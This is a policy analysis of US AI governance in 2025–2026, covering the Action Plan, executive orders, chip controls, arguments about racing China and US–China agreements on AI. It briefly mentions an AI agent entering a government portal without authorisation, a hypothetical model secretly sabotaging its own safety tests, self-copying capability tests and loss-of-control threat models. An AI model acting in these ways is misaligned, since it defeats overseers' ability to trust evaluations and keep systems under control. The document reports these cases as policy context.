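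If Conner is right, officials can delay a release without formal power to forbid it, perhaps because companies do not want to anger a government that is also a large customer. That would be a stricter guardrail than the order's wording suggests, but not a ceiling, because it would affect when a company releases a model and not how capable the model may be. The administration has continued to describe its approach as cooperative. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the administration announced an accord with AI companies in September, Vance praised working with the industry instead of regulating it.

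Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets the aim of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries and replaces a Biden memorandum that Trump considered too bureaucratic. Agencies are to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". A month earlier, the Department of War (the Pentagon) had announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks.

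The memorandum also requires that the AI these agencies adopt be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means people can monitor a system and take corrective action. Steerability means they can shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives they give it, which is close to what safety researchers mean by alignment. Agencies are to prioritize research on all four. These requirements apply to the AI the government uses and do not limit what companies may build or release to anyone else.

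One clause requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent a supplier from switching off military equipment during a war. It could also work against safety, because a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in its own model would need permission before withdrawing it.

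Critics thought the memorandum gave up too much caution. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, accused it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Trump also ordered a classified annex for sensitive issues, so the public text may not contain every restriction.

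### Two readings of the plan

A sympathetic reader could see the Action Plan as a pragmatic document with real safety content. It acknowledges that nobody fully understands frontier models, gives CAISI important work when the administration could have closed it, and asks for enforceable rules on synthetic DNA. The reader could also defend the lack of a capability threshold by arguing that good tests must be developed before anyone can set a sensible one. The June 2026 order fits this account, since less than a year after the plan called for testing, the administration was using tests to decide which models deserve special attention.

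The other reading is that the plan is about winning a race, and that its drafters care about safety when it helps them win. Ford (2025) summarised it in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* as a policy for achieving and keeping AI supremacy in a race with China, and the plan's full title begins "Winning the Race". Its drafters wanted interpretability research so that the armed forces could use AI more fully, and no result from its tests would oblige a developer to slow down. The history of the June order also supports this reading. The draft that Trump refused to sign in May was already voluntary and ruled out licensing, but he wanted even less oversight.

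For most military and commercial AI, the disagreement matters little in practice because safety and speed do not conflict. Generals do not want drones that ignore orders, and banks do not want software that invents transactions. The disagreement matters when a model is very useful, puts America further ahead of China, and cannot be shown to be safe. If the pragmatic reading is right, officials would want to hold such a model back once their tests revealed the problem, whereas if the race reading is right, they would release it and keep studying it.

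The Action Plan does not instruct officials to hold the model back, so the race reading fits the July 2025 text better. The pragmatic reading has become somewhat stronger since then. Under the June memorandum, a military or intelligence agency should refuse to adopt a superintelligence that nobody could monitor and correct. The company that built it could still run it and use it to train a successor.

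## What does winning the AI race mean, and why is it called the safer course?

When American officials talk about winning the AI race, they may mean selling the most AI, setting the world's standards, gaining a military advantage, building the most powerful system first, or staying ahead for good. Only building a particular system first has a clear finish line. The Trump administration argues that winning is safer than slowing down, because China would take any lead that America gave up. That argument relies heavily on the premises that China is racing for superintelligence and that whoever builds it first will control it.

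### What officials mean by winning

The five aims overlap, but a cap that kept AI below superintelligence would affect them differently.

| What winning means | Is there a finish line? | What would the cap do? |
|---|---|---|
| Having the largest AI ecosystem and market share | No, because customers can switch | Little, if American products still sell |
| Setting the world's standards | Only for one standard at a time | Little |
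| Having a military advantage | No, unless one side can disarm the other | Close off one source of advantage |
| Building the most powerful system first | Yes, if someone names the system | Rule out winning, if the system is superintelligence |
| Staying ahead indefinitely | No | Give the follower time to catch up |

Much of the Action Plan's foreign policy is about the ecosystem. The White House wants American chips, models and applications to be "the gold standard for AI worldwide". Trump spoke of getting "the entire world running on the backbone of American technology" when he launched the plan in July 2025, according to Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*. Companies can win customers with AI that falls well short of superintelligence, so this aim is compatible with a cap. A cap is also compatible with competing over standards. The White House complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape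 international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and American diplomats could oppose those efforts however capable AI was.

David Sacks said America must win "to remain the leading economic and military power" (Crowdfund Insider, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025). Military advantage normally needs constant upkeep, but some people expect superintelligence to confer a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to defeat any rival for good. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, said in an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds roughly this view. By Sheehan's account, Bessent thinks a Chinese superintelligence could demolish America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the country permanently subservient. If so, the race would end with a permanent winner. Anyone who believes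 this has a very strong reason to race, and would accept a cap only if sure that China could not break it.

Sheehan doubts the idea and says nuclear security specialists find it hard to accept. An attacker would have to disable almost all of a country's submarines and hidden missiles at once, because even a few remaining weapons could destroy several cities. Still, nobody knows what a superintelligence could invent, so the possibility is hard to dismiss.

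Trump also said that AI must be "pioneered first and best", but neither he nor the plan named a system that would decide the race. In September 2026 he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He did not say at what point America would have won and could stop defending its lead.

### The comparison with the space race

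The plan's introduction compares AI with the space race, and Trump said in his launch speech that the competition would test the country like nothing "since the dawn of the space age". But the space race had a finish line, which President John F. Kennedy set in 1961 when he called for landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The Soviet Union had already put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, so he needed a goal distant enough for America to catch up. Apollo 11 met that goal in July 1969, and everyone could see who had won. Americans last landed on the Moon in 1972.

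No official has said what achievement in AI would be equivalent to reaching the Moon. If it is superintelligence, the United States can win only by building what others want it to forgo, and if there is no such achievement, the race has no end. Either way, the comparison gives little reason to expect that the United States could win first and stop afterwards.

A rushed Moon landing could have killed the astronauts, whereas a rushed superintelligence could harm people everywhere, including in the country that won. The United States and the Soviet Union also reached some agreements during the space race. In 1967, while both were still trying to reach the Moon, they signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit. But that treaty left both free to finish the race, whereas a cap on superintelligence might stop today's rivals from finishing theirs.

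The space race is a better comparison if the drafters meant only that AI needs a national effort, with money, talent and political attention. An arms race is closer to a contest over relative power with no agreed end, and outside observers cited by The Hill also made that comparison.

### Selling chips and withholding them

The conflict between these aims is clearest in chip policy. Developers train and run AI on specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Selling as many of these chips as possible to China would increase America's market share but make it harder for America to stay ahead.

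In the Action Plan, the White House wants to export the full range of American AI technology, including chips, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", and calls failing to meet that demand an "unforced error". But it also wants to deny advanced chips to adversaries. Agencies are to explore features that reveal a chip's location, watch more closely for diverted chips, and restrict exports of parts for chipmaking machines as well as whole machines. If allies sell China what American firms may not, Washington could respond with tariffs.

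At the launch, Trump gave more attention to sales. He boasted of repealing Joe Biden's Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Biden's restrictions, he said, "drove even our friends into the arms of China". He said the "greatest threat of all" was to forfeit the race and force America's partners to use a rival's technology. On this view, a country can forfeit the race by refusing to sell, even if its laboratories stay ahead.

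In December 2025 Trump extended this approach to China itself, announcing on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits. Each sale might keep a Chinese developer dependent on American hardware and deprive a Chinese chipmaker of a customer, but it would also help the developer train a better model. Whether a sale counts as progress or a setback could therefore depend on how winning is measured.

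Chinese companies can also rent chips they are not allowed to buy. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, gives Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), American authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run the company.

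On 16 November, days after he resigned, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must identify their end users. Exporters also face new licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expected the rule to bring much more scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. ABC News reported that it took effect immediately, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gave the date as 19 November.

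An administration that had repealed Biden's limits on exports to most of the world was now adding licences for five countries where it presumably wanted American companies to win customers. This may be a sensible response to evidence of leaks, but licences that Washington can refuse also give governments a reason to seek alternatives to American technology. Many already want "sovereign AI", meaning AI that they control themselves, and Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* warned that talk of an "American" technology stack would encourage them.

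Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If so, Lutnick put good relations with Beijing ahead of keeping chips from China, at least for a while.

Chip controls do not limit what American companies may build, but they could help governments enforce a limit. Officials want location checks and lists of end users to keep China behind, and inspectors verifying an agreement could use the same information to look for secret training of a superintelligence. American chip sales could also help, since Washington can attach conditions to its own companies' exports but not to Chinese ones.

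### The administration's case for winning

Trump accepts that AI is dangerous. In his launch speech he spoke of its potential "for peril as well as for progress", and said its power was all the more reason for America to get there first. On 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters in Ireland that winning would help address the risks. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", without giving details, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning about "things that won't happen".

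House Speaker Mike Johnson put the case more carefully that weekend. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", but also said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. The two views are consistent, since someone can fear loss of control and still think that falling behind would make it worse.

When Thompson talks to people about AI safety, he often hears that America must slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't slow down. A supporter of primacy would add that if someone is going to build superintelligence, it had better be companies that answer to American courts and voters rather than to the Chinese Communist Party. Like Vance's story about the sabre, this argument holds for the risk of misuse but not for the risk of losing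 control, unless American companies would be more careful than Chinese ones.

#### The analogy with failed warnings

Trump argued his case at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Less than an hour earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "the responsible pacing of AI", drawing on a new UN scientific report that warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. According to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026), Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said the people predicting that AI will kill everyone are "the very same people" who predicted that global warming would do so within 12 years.

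Borenstein traces the 12-year figure to a 2018 UN report about the danger of exceeding 1.5 °C of warming, which did not predict that everyone would be dead. The people warning about AI are also not the same people who gave the climate warning. Trump was responding to a warning from inside the AI industry, made the day before, when Amodei called for slower development. Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*, notes that Geoffrey Hinton had also just told senators that Congress had about a year to act.

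A better version of the argument would use warnings about AI itself. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The laboratories carried on and no catastrophe followed, which is a fair reason to be sceptical of confident predictions of imminent doom. But the letter warned mainly about where development was heading, and the systems people fear most do not exist yet. A record of survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to record an extinction warning that had proved correct.

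#### The new name

Trump announced the new name for AI in the same speech and, according to Stan, said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". He was probably repeating the claim he had made about AI in Ireland, not setting out a plan to build superintelligence first.

Trump has disliked the name "artificial intelligence" since at least the launch of the Action Plan, when he said "I don't like anything that's artificial" and asked for a change. This suggests that the new name, "Super Intelligence", came more from his taste in words than from any decision about how capable AI should become. He signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September, after a White House summit with technology executives. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the executives signed a separate "SI" accord.

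The name could still affect policy. The adviser drafting a legal definition, which was due in late November, could make it cover every kind of AI. A law against developing "super intelligence" would then ban all AI, including spam filters. Trump's own remarks are already ambiguous. In November he said "It may be too super", which jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, takes to be about superintelligence. That would be a notable admission, but Trump may have meant AI in general.

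### Is China racing for superintelligence?

For years, many specialists thought that China's government and laboratories were not seriously trying to build AGI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the race between the United States and China to build superintelligence was largely a fiction. He found little evidence that Beijing had made superintelligence a goal, and warned that American talk of a race could provoke one.

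The evidence on AGI has become stronger since then. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) found AGI-linked targets in the "AI+" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Such plans used to be ambiguous because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. But ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that the latest Five-Year Plan treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks.

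Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 shows that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Many American researchers expect superintelligence to come from self-improvement, so a company that pursues self-improvement could build superintelligence without having made it a goal.

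AGI is not the same as superintelligence, and many Chinese scientists expect to reach AGI by a different route from American laboratories. ChinaTalk describes them as expecting AI to reach human level through contact with the physical world, for instance in robots, rather than through a sudden leap in software. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, found that top state-funded institutes were exploring this approach alongside large models. It suits China, which has many robot factories and too few advanced chips. If ChinaTalk is right, then even if Beijing decided to race, it would not rush to build the "software machine god" that American laboratories have in mind.

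The government also seems to care a great deal about putting AI to use. Sheehan says that Xi Jinping expects AI to improve many fields, such as manufacturing and science. Di argues in *China's AI Strategy* that China will prevail by offering developing countries cheap, open-source AI. This is close to the Action Plan's idea of winning through the largest ecosystem, which a country could do without superintelligence.

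On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is some evidence that Chinese leaders could come to see superintelligence as a danger rather than a prize. But it does not call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs cautions that it may reflect only the journal's own view.

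There is good evidence that China wants AGI but weak evidence that its government is racing for superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument therefore still has some force against officials who speak as if Beijing had already chosen to pursue superintelligence. It is less convincing as a reason to think China would stay behind if America stopped.

The effect of an American pause depends partly on how Chinese laboratories make progress. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who considers himself an outlier in taking their AGI ambitions seriously, told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers who can benefit from American work on alignment and security. A pause would probably slow Chinese progress too, because the laboratories would have less to copy and China is well behind in computing power. But it would shrink America's lead at the frontier, and a long enough pause would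 let China pass the United States. The claim that slowing down hands China the lead is therefore more plausible for a pause of several years than for one of a few months.

### Would being first give control?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reject the other premise. They grant race supporters' belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this belief makes racing self-defeating.

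If the winner could disarm everyone else, a rival about to lose would have a strong reason to sabotage the project or even start a war first. If an AI system were powerful enough to overwhelm another state's armed forces, it could probably overwhelm its own makers unless they had aligned it, and racing leaves them less time to align it. Even if they did, a small group would control a power that no court, legislature or army could check, which would endanger the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

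Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building superintelligence whatever the other does, so promises to stop tend to collapse. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer that both stop, and races only because it fears the other will not.

Which dilemma they face depends largely on how likely the winner is to keep control. To use invented numbers, suppose a government values sole control of superintelligence at 100, a world without superintelligence at 60, and losing control at −1,000. If its rival has stopped, building superintelligence beats stopping only if the chance of keeping control is above about 96%. If losing control counts as only −100, the threshold falls to 80%. Two people who agree about China can therefore disagree about racing, because one thinks alignment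 will be easy and superintelligence is worth building, while the other thinks alignment will be hard and would prefer that nobody built it.

But if China is building superintelligence anyway, America would face the risk of losing control whether or not it stopped, and might reasonably prefer to take that risk with its own system. Sheehan has doubts about decisive advantage but considers the prisoner's dilemma real. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore makes a better case for an agreement that both sides can verify than for stopping alone.

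Defenders of primacy also argue, with good reason, that a lead allows time for safety work. A country that is six months ahead can spend up to six months testing and aligning its system and still be first, while a country in a close race could lose its lead through even a short delay. RAND, a think tank that often advises the US government, has proposed a strategy along these lines. As Clark (2026) describes it in *Import AI 473*, the United States would try to secure its advantage while also investing in safety research, technology to verify possible agreements, and emergency plans. RAND reasons that because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go, the country should spend now to keep its options open.

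This is probably the best argument for primacy as the safer course, but it requires a lead long enough to solve alignment. A lead of months would be too short if alignment takes years. Chinese theft, which Lifland and colleagues think would probably succeed, could also shorten the lead.

The leader must also be willing to use its lead to work on safety. The primacy doctrine treats the lead itself as the thing to protect, so a government that used half of a six-month lead for safety would have lost half of what it was protecting. When a reporter asked Trump in Ireland whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, he replied that America was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way.

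## What limits has Washington accepted alongside China?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also reported an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. None of this limits how capable AI may become, and neither government has promised to slow down. Both governments published lists that include the September agreements, but the evidence for what the leaders agreed in November comes mostly from American officials' statements to journalists.

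### The Washington summit

Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, eleven days after telling reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep America's lead. The day before the meeting, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then find ways to check each other's compliance.

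Both governments at first suspected that warnings about AI's dangers were meant to help the other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" intended to give the United States the advantage. This suspicion is an obstacle to any limit, since each side may assume that a proposal to slow down is a trick.

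On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that "super intelligence" would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The Justice Department (DOJ) can prosecute people or sue companies that break the law, but it would mostly act after someone had done harm, which is little help if the harm is irreversible.

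Xi sounded quite different a few hours later, when he stood next to Trump and said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure that development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, and as a sign that Xi was somewhat open to setting boundaries.

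However, Xi did not propose a boundary, and he had reasons to sound responsible. Roytburg lists looser American chip controls among Xi's main requests that week, and in July China had launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Trump may therefore have been roughly right that Beijing did not want a halt either, even though Xi was much more willing to talk about the danger.

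### What the September agreements contain

Late on 25 September, the White House published the results of the visit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own list the next day, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The lists match almost word for word on AI. The two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents.

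The American and Chinese accounts differ in two ways. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's new name for AI. The Chinese list has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and never uses the new name. The White House also expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while China expected it "in November". Neither difference changes what anyone has to do, but since the two governments used different names for the talks, one side's account of a vaguer promise may not reflect a joint position.

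#### The dialogue

The wording commits the two governments only to meet and talk, not to reach a decision, publish anything or change their own rules. They had already held their first AI dialogue shortly before the summit, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side in those consultations and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side.

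Holding the talks inside a trade negotiation helps because Bessent and He meet often and have their presidents' attention. But they are also bargaining over tariffs and other economic disputes, so either government could make progress on AI conditional on something unrelated, or cancel a meeting over a trade quarrel.

Kratsios accepted talks with China, the country America most wants to beat, but still rejected an international authority. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States is committed to dialogue, but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had left this distinction open in New Delhi seven months earlier.

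#### The incident channel

The channel is the more practical of the two agreements. Before the summit, American officials proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Such a channel could prevent a war that neither side wants. ChinaTechNews mentions an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government portal in June without authorisation. If an American company's AI got into a Chinese military network, officers in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Washington could call quickly to explain what had happened and help both sides stop the intrusion. Beijing would be more likely to believe the explanation if the two governments had already used the channel for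 smaller incidents.

But neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. The fact sheet does not define the term, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November it was still not publicly known who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

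The definition matters a great deal for loss of control. Suppose a company found that a model it was using for research had secretly begun to sabotage its own safety tests. Nobody outside the company would have been harmed, and reporting the sabotage would show the rival how far the company had got. The other side would want this kind of early warning most, but a government would also be most tempted to withhold it. With no definition, it could do that without breaking any promise.

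According to China's list, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum covers military crises in general and could help in an emergency caused by AI, but they still had not finished it in September.

### Did the dialogue meet again by November?

It is not clear what limits Washington has accepted alongside China. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a nonprofit in New York, that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to the Xinhua report *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), he said the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue, although the White House had announced more than six weeks earlier that it was established. A week after Bessent's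 remarks, EconoTimes still described the November talks as due.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and talked about AI. Whether this counts as the promised exchange depends on what the dialogue is supposed to be. A conversation between presidents can give officials permission to work on a subject, but it is a poor substitute for specialists comparing how they test models. Xinhua's account of the meeting and Bessent's comments the next day, as Reuters reported them, do not mention a session of the dialogue, though officials may have met separately.

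According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in his speech that he expected the governments to use the talks to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. This goes further than exchanging views on risks and benefits. The administration already supported testing before release and had been asking American companies to do it voluntarily since June.

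Another report on the speech, ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), described the dialogue as covering model testing and serious incidents "without a commitment to slow AI development".

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump attended the annual summit in Shenzhen of APEC, a group of Pacific economies that works by consensus and voluntary commitments. On 19 November he told its leaders that super intelligence (SI) was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which needed careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" and would not allow it.

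Trump's phrase "control and stifle" may mean only controls that stifle. He was speaking loosely, and he had accepted some careful management a moment earlier. Taken literally, his remark rules out nearly everything people have proposed for superintelligence, since a ban, a pause and a permanent ceiling are all ways of controlling AI. IANS noted that he announced no new order or law and named no rule he wanted withdrawn.

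A day later Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and made his remark that the technology "may be too super". This is consistent with the APEC speech if he dislikes rules that slow companies down but would accept some that apply equally to both countries. That position would fit the primacy doctrine well, because a rule that also binds China does not obviously threaten the American lead. He may also have been improvising on both days. Within two months he spoke of leaving AI "exactly where it is", then promised to resist control, then spoke of joint guardrails, so no single remark reliably indicates what he would sign.

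#### The evidence for guardrails

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo is a news aggregator and lists no measures, so its report is weak evidence of an agreement and doesn't show what the guardrails are. It may simply reflect what Trump said. Even if the leaders did agree to establish guardrails, the two governments would still have to decide what they are.

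China's official account is more cautious. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website, Xi says the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view, not as something Trump accepted. It does not mention guardrails or record any comment from Trump on AI, although it does record him saying that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence.

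The omission does not prove that Xi accepted no specific limits on AI. Chinese officials may have wanted to show him leading on safety, or to avoid announcing rules before anyone had written them. But their account describes other things as agreed, including that the two sides would draw up an action plan for their relationship. If Xi had accepted specific limits, one might expect officials to say so, especially since he had been calling for human control since September.

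#### Humans in military decisions

Bessent gave the most specific account of an agreement after he returned from Shenzhen. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes him describing the rule in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

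The first version is much stricter than the others because it covers any military decision, including a drone choosing which vehicle to hit. A rule about launching major operations would let a general order the operation and leave thousands of smaller decisions to machines. All three versions also leave "involved" undefined, so the word covers both an officer who spends an hour examining a proposed strike and one who approves a list of targets that nobody has had time to check.

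In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent described the new understanding correctly, it extends that principle to all major military actions, including cyberattacks and conventional strikes that could lead to a nuclear war.

The promise may not require much change from the Pentagon, though. A 2012 directive already required that weapons allow commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Trump's June memorandum requires the AI that military agencies adopt to be controllable. Generals also generally want to decide for themselves when a war starts. Each side would have the most reason to break the promise if AI became so fast that keeping a human in the loop meant losing a battle. A foreign inspector could not easily tell whether a person or a program had given an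 order.

Xinhua's account of the summit has nothing about military AI, so the evidence for the understanding is mainly Bessent's word. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department had tightened access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met. American officials evidently saw no contradiction between agreeing with China on how armies may use AI and trying to stop China from catching up.

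### Does any of it cap capability?

No report of either summit describes a signed agreement specifically about AI. Both governments' published lists include the September items, but the evidence for the later ones comes from speeches and interviews.

| Item | How it is known | What is capped? | What ends it? | Does it depend on the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Both governments' lists | Nothing | Not stated | Yes, since talks need both sides |
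| Incident channel | Both governments' lists | Nothing | Not stated | Yes, in practice |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech | Nothing | Not stated | Yes, since each side must share |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remark | Not stated | Not stated | Probably, if they are joint |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview | How armed forces use AI, not how capable it is | Not stated | Not stated, though both leaders reportedly agreed to it |

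The military understanding is the only item in the table that describes conduct a country must avoid. Both countries could still build superintelligence and use it to advise their generals without breaking the promise, as long as a person gave the final order. If the system planned much better than any officer, the person giving the order might approve whatever it recommended, keeping formal authority but exercising little judgment.

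Xi's principle that AI must always remain under human control could in theory require far more. Researchers still have no proven way to control superintelligence, so a government that took "always" seriously would in effect have to ban superintelligence until they found one. Bessent's phrase about keeping human judgment "firmly in command" implies something similar.

Neither man drew that conclusion. In Shenzhen, Xi also told APEC leaders that AI was one of the "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged them to use more of it. Officials probably mean that developers should keep trying to control AI as they improve it, not that they should stop if they can't. Advocates of a ban can still cite the principle when they ask either government how it plans to keep a superintelligence under control.

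### A first step, or talk that costs nothing?

Optimists see these agreements as a first step toward larger ones. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the Washington summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it created because they could stop disputes from escalating. Limiting superintelligence jointly with China would require people in both countries who know each other, a way to report problems and some agreement about how to measure what a model can do, all of which the dialogue could supply. If specialists from both countries learned to run the same test for, say, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, a later agreement could use that test as a threshold.

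The shift in Washington's position also supports the optimists. In September 2025, Kratsios called existential risk an ideological fixation. A year later Bessent proposed a warning system to Beijing, and by November he was discussing shared testing methods and human control of armed force. China's foreign ministry had meanwhile called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

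During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the hotline probably did not produce the treaty. The two countries had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both into wanting results. Washington and Beijing have no comparable negotiation alongside their current dialogue.

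America gave up almost nothing. A president who cared only about staying ahead could have accepted every item in the table, since no American company has to delay a model, share one with China or refrain from training a larger one. The channel might even help the country with the most capable AI most, because its experiments may be the first to go wrong and it would then want a way to reassure its rival.

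Sharing alerts and testing methods with China has small drawbacks. An alert could reveal what a laboratory had been working on, and good testing methods might help Chinese developers find faults in their own models. But a government can choose how much to disclose, and safer Chinese models would also benefit Americans. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

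The sceptical interpretation explains the record up to December better, because Trump and Bessent kept insisting on the American lead while they made these agreements. The optimists could still be right, because first steps usually require little sacrifice, and such agreements look much the same whether or not more demanding ones will follow. The optimists would have stronger evidence if Washington accepted a rule that could hold back an American company while it was ahead, such as a duty to tell China about a dangerous capability before releasing the model.

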